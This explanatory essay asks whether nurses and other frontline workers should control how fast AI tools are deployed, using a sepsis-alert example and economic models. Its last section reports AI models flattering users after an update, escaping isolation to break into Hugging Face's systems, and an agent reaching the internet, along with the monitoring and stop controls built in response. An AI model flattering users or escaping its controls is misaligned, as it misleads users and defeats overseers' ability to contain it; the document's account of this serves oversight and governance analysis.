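# Should frontline practitioners decide how fast AI is deployed?

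## What does it mean for practitioners to set the pace of AI deployment?

Practitioner control of AI deployment is a proposal to let the people who do a job decide how quickly an AI system spreads through it. Practitioners are frontline workers who see individual cases, such as nurses, doctors, journalists and air traffic controllers. Today employers mostly make this decision, within limits that software makers and regulators set. In 2024, National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, called for an immediate pause on AI in health care and for nurses to have more say over whether and how hospitals deploy it. The main argument for practitioner control is safety, because practitioners are present when the system gets something wrong.

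Suppose a hospital with 20 wards buys software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its nurses currently screen for sepsis by hand, with a checklist every four hours. The software calculates a risk score from the pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results in each patient's electronic record, and sends an alert to the nurse's phone when the score passes a threshold. Real hospitals use similar tools. Someone has to decide which wards get the software, in what order, and what happens to the checklist.

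If the vendor sets the pace, all 20 wards probably go live in the same week, because the licence covers every bed and the vendor's trainers are on site. Management would more likely start with two wards, check the average results after three months, and add the others on a schedule that follows the budget year. It would also have a reason to retire the checklist early, because it paid partly to save nursing hours. A regulator would keep the tool out of every ward until the vendor had filed enough evidence. After that, it would have little interest in when each ward started, though it might pull the product everywhere if there were reports of harm.

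Suppose instead that the ward staff set the pace. The nurses and doctors on one ward run the tool alongside the checklist and meet every fortnight to review the cases it missed and its false alarms. The next ward starts when they agree that it should. They might hold the rollout at ward 6 for three months because the alerts go off for nearly everyone recovering from surgery, or they might go faster than management had planned because the night shift wants the tool.

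### Spread, and the withdrawal of checks

Release is the vendor's decision to make the tool available. Deployment happens when the hospital switches it on in ward 3. Adoption is how far the nurses on ward 3 use it, including whether they open its alerts and act on them. A hospital can deploy the tool to 20 wards and get adoption in only five. Adoption can also get ahead of deployment when staff use AI tools their employer has not approved (shadow use), for instance by typing a patient's results into a chatbot on their own phones.

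Pace covers how fast a system spreads to more users, sites and tasks, and also how fast the human checks on it disappear. An example shows why the definition should include the checks. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 sepsis cases a year, 50 per ward. The checklist misses 20 percent of them, the tool misses 30 percent, and the two fail independently. With the checklist alone, staff miss 200 cases a year. If the hospital deploys the tool in all 20 wards and keeps the checklist, staff miss a case only when both fail, which is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent, or 60 cases. If it instead deploys the tool in a single ward and drops the checklist there, that ward goes from 10 missed cases a year to 15. The hospital-wide rollout cuts misses by 70 percent, while the seemingly more cautious pilot increases them because it removes the checklist. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since the tool and the checklist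 use the same vital signs, but even if their failures overlapped completely, the wide rollout would add no misses and the pilot would still add five.

That calculation assumes that nurses fill in the checklist as carefully as before, and they may not. Because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a nurse who sees no alert might only glance at a patient she would otherwise have examined. Checks can lapse this way without anyone deciding to withdraw them.

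The usual answer to such risks is staged deployment, in which the hospital extends the system in steps and decides at each step whether to continue, hold or withdraw. The decision point between two steps is called a gate, and it needs a test that the system must pass and a named person or body to make the decision. In medicine, one early stage can be a silent trial, which runs the system on live cases but hides its output from staff so that it cannot affect care. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial in 2024 at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, that stored a model's forecasts for 1,052 admissions where no clinician could see them.

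Silent trials can catch large failures. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC (the probability that it ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one) fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases, which is no better than chance. The researchers traced the fall to shifts in the infants' ages, the kidney affected and the image format, and after corrections the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. A silent trial cannot measure how clinicians react to the tool, because they never see its output. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which lays out six stages with "evidence gates" for a heart-drug model, therefore leaves automation bias to later studies in which clinicians can see the output.

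Practice is less orderly than these schemes. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use. A gate also needs both a test and someone with the authority to say no. A score of 0.85 might satisfy the finance director but not the night nurse, so it matters which of them has that authority.

### The ladder of powers

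Most discussions of who has that authority go back to *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein, a former US federal adviser on citizen participation in urban programmes. She ranked eight forms of participation by how much power they gave the people affected. She classed informing and consulting as "tokenism" when officials offer nothing more, because people can speak but cannot make anyone heed them. Real power began with partnership, where citizens could negotiate. She admitted that the ladder was a simplification and that the real world might have 150 rungs. Researchers on employment use a similar scale. *Literature review on direct worker participation* (Franca, Kirov and Tros, 2024) presents an "escalator" that runs from information through communication, consultation and co-determination to control.

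For AI at work, eight powers are worth separating:

| Power | What ward staff can do about the sepsis tool | Does it control pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn that ward 7 goes live on 1 March | No |
| Being consulted | Give their views before managers decide | No, though it may influence it |
| Joint committee | Sit with managers on the body that reviews results | Only if the committee's vote binds |
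| Override | Act against the tool's output for one patient | No, only single decisions |
| Choosing whether to use | Leave the alerts switched off | Partly, through adoption |
| Delay | Hold ward 7 until the false alarms fall | Yes, for a time |
| Stop | Switch the tool off where it already runs | Yes, it reverses the spread |
| Veto | Refuse the tool, or refuse to give up the checklist | Yes |

The European Union (2015) defines consultation, in the consolidated text of its 2002 directive on employees' rights, as an "exchange of views and establishment of dialogue". By that definition alone, an employer can consult workers fully and then do what it always intended. Advice to managers tends to stop at consultation. The business school MIT Sloan, for example, recommends that leaders ask for workers' input at four stages of a technology's design and introduction. The American Nurses Association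 wants nurses to "help shape the decisions" about AI, which could mean either an advisory role or a vote. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which adapts Arnstein's ladder to AI governance, counts user surveys and one-off consultations as tokenism unless enforceable rights come with them. It discusses remedies including pause triggers, which are conditions that halt a system when met.

In practice, workers' powers are mostly weak. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, surveyed 1,634 American union members about software that monitors and manages workers. The survey found that 38 percent knew of any contract clause on these tools, most often a duty to notify workers. A majority felt they had no meaningful input into how their workplace used technology. Because of the kind of software it covered, the survey is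 only a rough guide to clinical AI.

Some union contracts give workers a stronger say over new technology. Kresge (2020), in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, sorts the rights that unions have won into notice, negotiation before the technology arrives, and a share in the decision itself. Notice can slow a rollout slightly if the period is long. Negotiation affects pace directly where it covers timing and the order in which work groups switch over. The effect of a notice-and-bargain clause on pace, which requires the employer to warn the union and then negotiate, depends on whether the employer may proceed during talks. Joint committees also vary in their effect, since many only make recommendations.

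People most often confuse control of pace with the right to override, which lets a practitioner act against an AI recommendation. A nurse can dismiss every alert on her shift, but the hospital can still introduce the system on another ward. National Nurses United lists the two powers as separate principles for AI. One gives clinicians the right to override AI decisions without fear of discipline, and another gives unions the chance to bargain over "whether and how" an employer brings in a technology, before it selects one. Legislators have concentrated on overrides. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act*, a bill from October 2025, would protect health professionals who go against an AI output. In July, National Nurses United (2026) included a right to override any AI output in its demands on North Carolina.

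The right to override an AI tool can work against the nurse who holds it. If a patient is harmed after the tool gives a wrong output, the hospital or the vendor can argue that the nurse was free to ignore it. A California State Assembly analysis describes a bill that would bar this defence for defendants who developed, modified or used the tool. Without such a rule, the nurse can be blamed for a tool whose deployment she had no power to delay.

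A formal power to set the pace may also give practitioners little control in practice. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) borrows from economics the distinction between formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what happens. Its signs of real authority include whether the AI's output goes to the worker or to a supervisor, and whether the workplace has a procedure for disagreements between the two. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for anyone on staff able to override the AI scheduling system. Someone at the hospital presumably had formal authority over the schedule, but she still works the shift she had asked not to work.

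### One clinician or the whole ward

Each of these powers also works differently depending on who holds it. Under individual control, each clinician chooses for herself, while under collective control the choice belongs to a team, a union or a works council, which is an elected body that represents a company's employees and has legal rights to information, consultation or joint decision. Collective control does not require representatives. Franca and colleagues point out that when a self-organised team settles a matter at its regular meeting, its members participate both directly and collectively.

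Individual choice suits tools that one person can stop using on her own. A nurse can switch off alerts on her own phone, but she cannot opt out of software that assigns the whole ward's shifts. If the emergency team also uses the sepsis score to decide whom to visit first, her refusal to use it changes nothing for her patients. Individual nurses may also see too few failures to recognize a problem. At the miss rate assumed earlier, the tool misses 15 patients a year in each ward. A ward that pooled its cases would see all 15, but spread over 30 nurses, that is one miss per nurse every two years, which any of them could reasonably put down to bad luck.

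Collective control also has drawbacks. A vote binds the nurse who lost it, whether she wanted the tool or distrusted it. Arnstein warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and the same is true of hospital staff. The nurse who answers the false alarms and the doctor who gets earlier referrals may want opposite things. What a group can decide also depends on its size. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), a framework for AI in newsrooms, separates participation at one desk, across a whole organisation, and across a profession through unions and associations. A ward could set its own starting date, but to influence the vendor's release or a national standard for sepsis tools, its staff would need an organisation that extends well beyond the hospital.

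### Three claims

The safety argument for practitioner control rests on three claims, and it needs all of them.

To set the pace of AI deployment, practitioners must be able to see the AI's errors. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, drew on an international study of workers' experiences to argue that employers should treat workers as subject-matter experts. It also observes that workers rarely have direct influence over how AI is introduced in their workplaces. Their expertise does make some errors obvious. For example, a nurse who finds a feverish, confused patient and no alert knows that something is wrong. Other errors show up only across many cases. The researchers who ran the kidney model found that its performance had collapsed by comparing predictions with outcomes, in a trial that hid the predictions from clinicians.

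Practitioners must also act on what they see, by overriding the output, reporting the failure or voting to delay deployment in the next ward. Automation bias, a short-staffed shift or fear of a manager can prevent this. Stop authority, a worker's recognised right to halt an operation without a manager's prior approval, removes only the fear of a manager.

Finally, their power to delay must change the outcome. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to adjust the threshold, train the staff or drop the tool; otherwise the same harm happens later. On the figures above, with the checklist kept, staff without the tool miss about 12 sepsis cases a month that they would have caught with it, so the delay has to prevent more harm than those missed cases cause.

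## Why might practitioner control make deployment safer?

An AI system that works in one hospital often works worse in the next. Supporters of practitioner control argue that practitioners know the local conditions that cause this. Many practitioners are also personally accountable for harm to patients, and few have committed to a launch date. They would therefore tend to introduce a system one site at a time, so that a fault would cause harm at one site rather than 20 before someone noticed it.

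### Knowledge of the ward

Hospitals differ in how common a disease is, which patients other doctors send them, and which scanners, laboratory tests and record systems they use. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, a hospital should expect a model's performance to drop when these conditions change. For example, when researchers tested a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, on outside patients, it scored an AUC of only 0.63 (*Moving beyond the benchmarks*, 2026), far below the advertised figure.

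A model can also perform worse at another site of the same organisation. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (2026), researchers applied a model from a hospital network's main site at smaller sites. It ranked patients almost as well as before, but its calibration worsened, meaning that its risk estimates matched patients' true risk less closely. The usual remedy is to adjust the model on local data, but two smaller sites had treated too few patients to meet the guidelines for doing that.

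A ward nurse knows things about her patients that the developer's data leave out. On a surgical ward, she might know that nearly everyone has a fast pulse the day after an operation, and that the night shift enters its readings an hour late. Either could distort a sepsis score. But the studies of Epic's model and the hospital network tested only whether models perform worse in new settings. The researchers compared many predictions with outcomes and did not ask whether any nurse had noticed a problem.

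Many hospitals do not check how accurate predictive models are on their own patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that, of 2,425 American hospitals that use such models, 61 percent evaluate accuracy on their own patients and 44 percent look for bias. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas do so less often. In hospitals without these checks, ward staff may be the only people able to notice that something is wrong.

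The idea that knowledge like this should carry authority comes from an old argument about economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked whether a central board or many separate people would make better use of what a society knows. He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he thought almost everyone also had some "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty. He argued that statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central planner because they lump together items whose differences matter to the decision, so the planner would have to leave some decisions to the "man on the spot".

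Hayek's claim is weaker than the case for practitioner control needs. He wrote that local knowledge gets used if the person who has it either makes the decision or actively cooperates in making it, so a manager who took consultation seriously might satisfy him. He also held that the man on the spot cannot decide well from his own surroundings alone and needs information about the wider economy. In a market, prices provide this information, so a manufacturer needs to know only that tin costs more, not why it is scarce. Ward 7 has no such signal, so its staff will not know that ward 3 had trouble with the tool last month unless somebody collects and circulates reports.

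### Deference to expertise

Safety researchers arrived at a similar idea by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier had the authority to suspend flying, and in the right circumstances was obliged to. Officers might review his judgement afterwards, but they would not punish him for being wrong. The researchers had expected a strict hierarchy to run everything by the book.

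In 1999, the psychologist Karl Weick and two colleagues, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, turned observations of this kind into a general principle. They first called it "underspecification of structures", according to The Field Guide's summary of their paper, *Organizing for High Reliability*. It later became known as "deference to expertise". In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) write that authority in highly reliable organisations "migrates to the people with the most expertise, regardless of their rank". They add that experience does not guarantee expertise, since people can repeat the same experience for years and learn little from it. So the principle does not favour frontline staff as such. If a decision about an AI tool depends on its error rate across 5,000 patients, deference to expertise would mean letting the hospital's data analyst decide.

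In Weick and Sutcliffe's main case, the front line was both right and wrong. In May 2000 a crew in New Mexico deliberately lit a fire to clear 300 acres of hazardous land. At three in the morning the man in charge asked for a fresh crew of 20, but the dispatcher would not decide until his supervisor came in at seven. The fire escaped that afternoon and eventually did $1 billion of damage. Weick and Sutcliffe fault the dispatcher for deferring to rank instead of to the expertise of the man in charge of the burn. But that man had also underrated the burn's difficulty, because he used a rating scale that someone had posted online by mistake. Neighbouring agencies were nervous because four deliberate fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks. An outsider with that information might have stopped the burn before it began.

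The carrier study cannot show that deference made the ships safe, because the researchers had no similar ships without deference to compare them with. Roberts later noted in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units in the early research did not necessarily represent their whole organisations. Evidence on accidents in other industries comes closer to testing whether deference improves safety.

The sailor's power to halt the day's flying is also different from the power to decide when the Navy adopts a new landing system. Crews kept to proven methods until some unit had demonstrated and documented an improvement in the field. Even then, Rochlin and colleagues found that no two carriers were quite alike, and each crew had to learn by trial and error how to position aircraft on its own deck. That supports deploying AI site by site, though it doesn't settle who should choose the sites.

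### Liability and launch dates

A nurse or doctor whose patient is harmed can be sued or lose their licence, while a vendor may have limited its liability by contract. In the economic model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), a firm that bears only part of the damage from a new technology adopts it earlier than is best for society. This gives some reason to expect people who bear more of the damage to choose a slower pace, closer to what is best for society.

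Practitioners could also be too cautious. A nurse who is blamed for an AI tool's errors but gets no credit for the patients it saves might prefer never to have it. Liability could instead push her to rely on the tool too much. If a lawyer can ask why she ignored an alert, following the tool protects her even when it does not help the patient. Which effect is stronger probably depends on local law and on how the hospital treats mistakes.

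A launch date makes warning signs harder to notice. Weick and Sutcliffe remark of the New Mexico fire that signs against burning are hard to spot when 20 people are standing around ready to start. Rochlin and colleagues followed an aircraft carrier that had lost two weeks of preparation to a budget cut. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. A vendor that has booked its trainers and a manager whose budget already counts the saved nursing hours are under similar pressure to go ahead.

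Ward staff usually have no such commitment, but they can still go along with a schedule they are not ready for, as the Navy did. The Navy had a "can-do" culture, and its people were reluctant to say they were not ready until the situation had become serious.

### One ward or 20

Suppose the hospital can either switch on its sepsis tool in all 20 wards at once, or pilot it in one ward for four weeks and extend it to the rest if staff there find no fault. The tool is faulty with probability q. Each week of use in one ward does harm h if the tool is faulty and brings benefit b if it is sound. If the tool is faulty, staff in the pilot ward notice within the four weeks with probability d, and the hospital then drops it.

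The two plans differ in what happens to the other 19 wards during those four weeks, or 76 ward-weeks. If the tool is sound, the pilot gives up 76b. If the tool is faulty and the pilot ward notices, the pilot avoids 76h. If the pilot ward misses the fault, the pilot avoids nothing, because the other wards suffer the same harm a month later. The 76 cancels, and the pilot pays when

q × d × h > (1 − q) × b

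Suppose a faulty week does ten times as much harm as a sound week does good, so h = 10b. If the pilot ward always notices a fault, the pilot is worthwhile once q, the probability of a fault, exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the ward notices a fault only 30 percent of the time, q has to exceed 25 percent.

A 30 percent chance that a ward detects a faulty tool (d) is not an especially pessimistic assumption. If a hospital has 1,000 sepsis cases a year, one ward sees about four in four weeks. Suppose a sound tool misses 30 percent of cases, a faulty one misses 50 percent, and staff raise the alarm if the tool misses at least three of the four. They will catch the faulty tool 31 percent of the time and raise a false alarm about the sound one 8 percent of the time. Staff may also overlook a miss that happens in front of them, so experiments on how often professionals catch AI errors are directly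 relevant to d.

Over the same four weeks, all 20 wards together would see about 77 cases. A sound tool would miss about 23 of them and a faulty one about 38, and anyone keeping count would probably notice the difference. The inequality's weakest simplification is therefore its assumption that a fault takes four weeks to find under both plans. If 20 wards pooled their reports and found the fault in one week, immediate deployment would cause 20 ward-weeks of harm, compared with four for a pilot that always finds the fault. The pilot would then prevent 16 ward-weeks of harm instead of 76, while the loss from delay stayed the same, so the threshold for q would rise from 9 to 32 percent.

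The calculation's other simplifications matter less or are easier to correct. It treats all wards as alike, leaves out the cost of running the pilot, and assumes that the pilot ward never rejects a sound tool. It also ignores the extra four weeks that the pilot ward spends with a fault it has missed. Counting those weeks raises the threshold from 25 percent to about 28 percent.

The ratio of ten also favors the pilot. On the earlier figures, a sound tool used alongside the checklist prevents seven missed cases per ward each year. The worst a tool could do, measured in missed cases, is catch nobody after the hospital has scrapped the checklist. The ward would then miss the 40 cases a year that the checklist used to catch, a little under six times the benefit. At that ratio, the thresholds rise to about 15 percent if the ward always notices and 37 percent if it notices 30 percent of the time.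 A bad tool would do much less harm in a hospital that keeps the checklist, so that hospital has less reason to start small.

A manager could run this pilot as easily as a nurses' committee could. Practitioner control changes the result mainly by raising d, the chance that somebody notices the fault, that they report it, and that the hospital acts on the report. If the chances of these three steps are 60, 70 and 70 percent, d is about 0.3. If the ward staff can halt the rollout themselves, the last chance becomes 100 percent, d rises to 0.42, and the threshold for q falls from 25 to 19 percent. Managers would achieve the same result by acting on every report, so the case for giving staff this power depends on how often managers would otherwise overrule or ignore them.

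### What the economic models assume

Economists have asked how fast a whole economy should adopt AI, and their answers depend on how people learn about its dangers. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, and the damage grows with the technology's power. After a disaster, a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

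A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain now outweighs the expected loss. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be unable to switch back, and how much damage it would then suffer. Sectors with little to lose switch first, and the rest follow as a disaster comes to seem less likely, slowly at first and then faster. In the paper's illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, the disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors could not switch back. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. The more powerful technology spreads more slowly because its misuse does more damage, and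 because a short delay sacrifices little output when so much growth lies ahead.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. In their model, people learn by waiting, so a nurse who uses the tool every day learns nothing that a bystander doesn't. The model therefore supports slow deployment but removes the main reason for letting practitioners set the pace. The closest it comes to an argument for practitioner control is that firms ignore part of the damage. The paper's proposed remedies are taxes on use and a rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, and a government would have to impose both.

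Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover AI's harms by using it. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to deploy AI in one period and may change course in the next. If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in time equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Early adoption therefore produces information as well as benefits, as long as the planner can reverse it.

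The ward figures show the size of the effect. Suppose a sound tool gains b in each period, a harmful one loses 10b, and both periods count equally. A planner who could learn nothing would deploy only if the chance that the tool was harmful were below 9 percent. A planner who could deploy everywhere, learn from the first period, and withdraw a harmful tool before the second would accept a chance of up to 17 percent.

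If nobody can reverse adoption, the same planner deploys everywhere only when the chance of harm is below about 5 percent. At 9 percent the planner does best to start with about half of all sites, and above about 11 percent with none. Learning by doing thus makes an optimist more careful when adoption is irreversible, but it may lead a mild pessimist to try the tool in some places instead of refusing it.

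One ward in 20 is 5 percent adoption, so on Gans's assumption a single pilot ward would discover a fault only 5 percent of the time. With d = 0.05, the ward inequality favours the pilot over immediate deployment only if the probability that the tool is faulty exceeds 67 percent. The choice between starting small and starting everywhere therefore depends largely on how well one site can reveal a fault. One ward is enough if any nurse who meets the fault will recognise it, but a small pilot achieves little apart from delay if the fault shows only in totals. Gans himself recommended more small-scale experiments in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an opinion piece from June 2024, because they could identify harms while it was still possible to limit them.

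His model has a single planner and no firms or other actors, but he does point to a problem with dividing the decision. When governments can learn from each other's experience, each gains by letting another go first, and together they tend to learn too little. Wards would face the same problem. If all 20 could delay, each might prefer that another ward try the tool first, and someone would still have to choose which ward did.

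*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning and comes closer to the question of who should decide. In its model, a regulator faces a company that knows more about the technology but cares too little about the harm, or stands to gain too much from success. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can spread by each date and changes as evidence comes in. The company may go slower than the limit. This is safe because the company is biased towards speed, so if even it wants to hold back, society would want that too.

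A hospital could copy this arrangement by letting management or a regulator cap the pace of deployment and letting wards go slower if they choose. But the reasoning applies to a party that tends to favour speed. Staff who fear for their jobs may hold back for reasons unrelated to patients, in which case their hesitation is weaker evidence of a fault.

Other models specify who decides. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a regulator chooses between immediate release and a controlled trial, and then releases or withdraws the system. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), Tewari, who works at an investment firm, models a company that can deploy, pilot or wait. Piloting is better than waiting only when the know-how it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. The company considers its own surplus but not harm to other people. None of these models includes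 a practitioner.

| Model | How people learn | Who chooses | Best pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | A planner for the whole economy | Slow at first, then faster |
| Gans | By using the AI | A single planner | Faster if reversible; often partial if not |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both ways | A company under a regulator's cap | Up to a cap that moves with the evidence |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | By a controlled trial | A regulator | Immediate release or a trial, then release or withdrawal |
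| Tewari | By running a pilot | The company that adopts | Often an early pilot and a late commitment |

### When the argument fails

Practitioners cannot slow a rollout in response to a fault that no single case reveals. Suppose a sepsis tool works badly for one group that makes up a tenth of patients. A ward with 50 cases a year would see about five patients from that group, and its staff would need years to notice the pattern even if they were looking for it. Faults can also appear after the pilot ends. According to *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, a model trained on past patients may degrade unnoticed as devices, clinical practice and the frequency of disease change. To catch such faults, a hospital needs somebody to count outcomes across wards and over years, and giving ward staff the decision helps only if those counts reach them.

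A pilot also limits only the harm that a hospital can stop. Weick and Sutcliffe observe that with some high-risk technologies, the first error is also the last trial, so people can't learn from mistakes. If software that controls drug pumps could deliver a lethal dose, even a one-ward pilot is too dangerous. If a tool has sent patient records to an outside server, voting to switch it off will not retrieve them.

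Acemoglu and Lensman give a less dramatic example: once schools adopt language models, it may be impossible to roll back their use even if they turn out to harm learning. A careful teacher who tried one for a term could start something she could not undo. Protection against harms like these has to come mostly from tests that developers and regulators run before the technology reaches practitioners.

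Practitioners are also best placed to protect the people they see, but they may overlook harm to others. A newsroom's staff may be pleased with an AI drafting tool whose errors do most of their damage after other outlets copy them. Staff on one hospital ward might judge a sepsis alert tool a success and want to go faster, even if its flood of alerts keeps the emergency team busy while a patient on another ward waits. Acemoglu and Lensman note that when a firm's losses differ from society's, even the order in which sectors adopt a technology can be wrong, because the first to adopt it may be those where other people have the most to lose. The same would be true of practitioners who bore few of the losses.

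Finally, practitioners' own interests could bias their judgement of whether a tool is safe, since it may threaten their jobs or take over a task they dislike. Suppose that staff on a pilot ward always notice a fault, but fear for their jobs and reject a sound tool 30 percent of the time. If a rejection keeps the tool out of all 20 wards for a year, the pilot is worthwhile only when the chance that the tool is faulty exceeds 32 percent, compared with 9 percent if staff never rejected a sound tool. If a rejection instead delays the rollout by four weeks, after which someone else reviews the evidence and decides correctly, the threshold is only about 12 percent. Where staff have a strong stake in the outcome, a power to delay therefore does much less harm than a veto.

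## How do AI developers stage a release, and who decides?

Before a hospital can deploy an AI system, a developer has to release it, and the large AI companies already do this in steps. Like the gates a hospital would use, theirs involve a test and a decision about whether to proceed, which the developer almost always makes.

### From GPT-2 to partial traffic

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

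OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse and to let outside researchers study the versions already released. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the text. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last increase in size made the text only slightly more convincing. When OpenAI published the full model, it cited these scores and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It made the decision alone. Because it had published the weights, the file that contains the parameters, anyone who had downloaded a version could keep running it. OpenAI therefore could not withdraw a version, and at each stage could only hold back the next size.

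When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and let customers send text to the model through an interface, at first admitting them from a waiting list. Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, later called this structured access. The developer decides who may use the model and how many requests they may send. It can also withhold more powerful options, such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data), until it has seen how people use the basic version. It monitors traffic for signs of misuse, such as requests that look like attempts at fraud or hacking, and can close the account or switch the model off the same day.

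Structured access makes a release reversible, which in Gans's model is a reason to spread a technology faster. But it also leaves the developer in control after the sale. A ward might spend two months testing version 3 of a sepsis tool, then find that the vendor has switched the ward to version 4. The vendor also sees only the score its model returned, so it never learns whether the patient had sepsis unless the hospital reports back.

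Software companies also stage updates through what engineers call a canary release, in which a small share of requests goes to the new version first. Suppose a chatbot handles a million requests a day and its maker sends 1 percent of them to a new version. If the old version crashes on one request in 1,000 and the new one on three, the new one will crash about 30 times on the first day instead of ten. Engineers set a crash limit beforehand, and a script sends everyone back to the old version when crashes pass it. The method works well for anything that software can count, but it would miss a wrong sepsis score, which looks just like a right one until somebody examines the patient.

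In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead with the launch, found that the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and began to withdraw it three days later. The company afterwards called the launch the wrong decision. The testers were judging individual conversations, much as a nurse judges individual patients, and they had noticed something that the overall results did not show. This is only one case, though, and launches that go well despite a tester's doubts are rarely written up.

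### OpenAI's gates in 2026

By late 2026 OpenAI restricted its own staff's access to new models as well as the public's. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out three stages, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The table is based on a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). In it, "alignment" means that a model behaves as its developer intends, and "classifiers" are filters that detect dangerous requests or actions.

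| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out |
| Staff use | Employees in daily work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Whether the model evades restrictions, how easy it is to monitor, and how it behaves in replays of past coding sessions |
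| Release | The public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards | More safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testers |

The early gates are a response to an accident. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a gate at release would not have prevented the accident.

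The triggers for stopping are most precise in the research stage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People close to the work may therefore pause it without first confirming a breach.

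A month later, on 20 September, an AI agent in training reached the internet through a gap in the network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert had top priority, they exceeded the limit by about two hours. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Jobs now stop automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

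The decision to release a model depends more on judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model at the next level up, "Critical", it must also do so during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A Critical rating does not block a release by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first Critical rating, for the Astra model's cybersecurity abilities, and the stronger safeguards that the rating requires.

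The board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's conversion from a non-profit structure. None of these bodies includes the nurses, lawyers or programmers who will use the model at work, though OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists consultation with internal and external experts among the sources for its risk assessments, which leaves room for practitioners to advise. Other developers have similar arrangements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight among the policies' common features.

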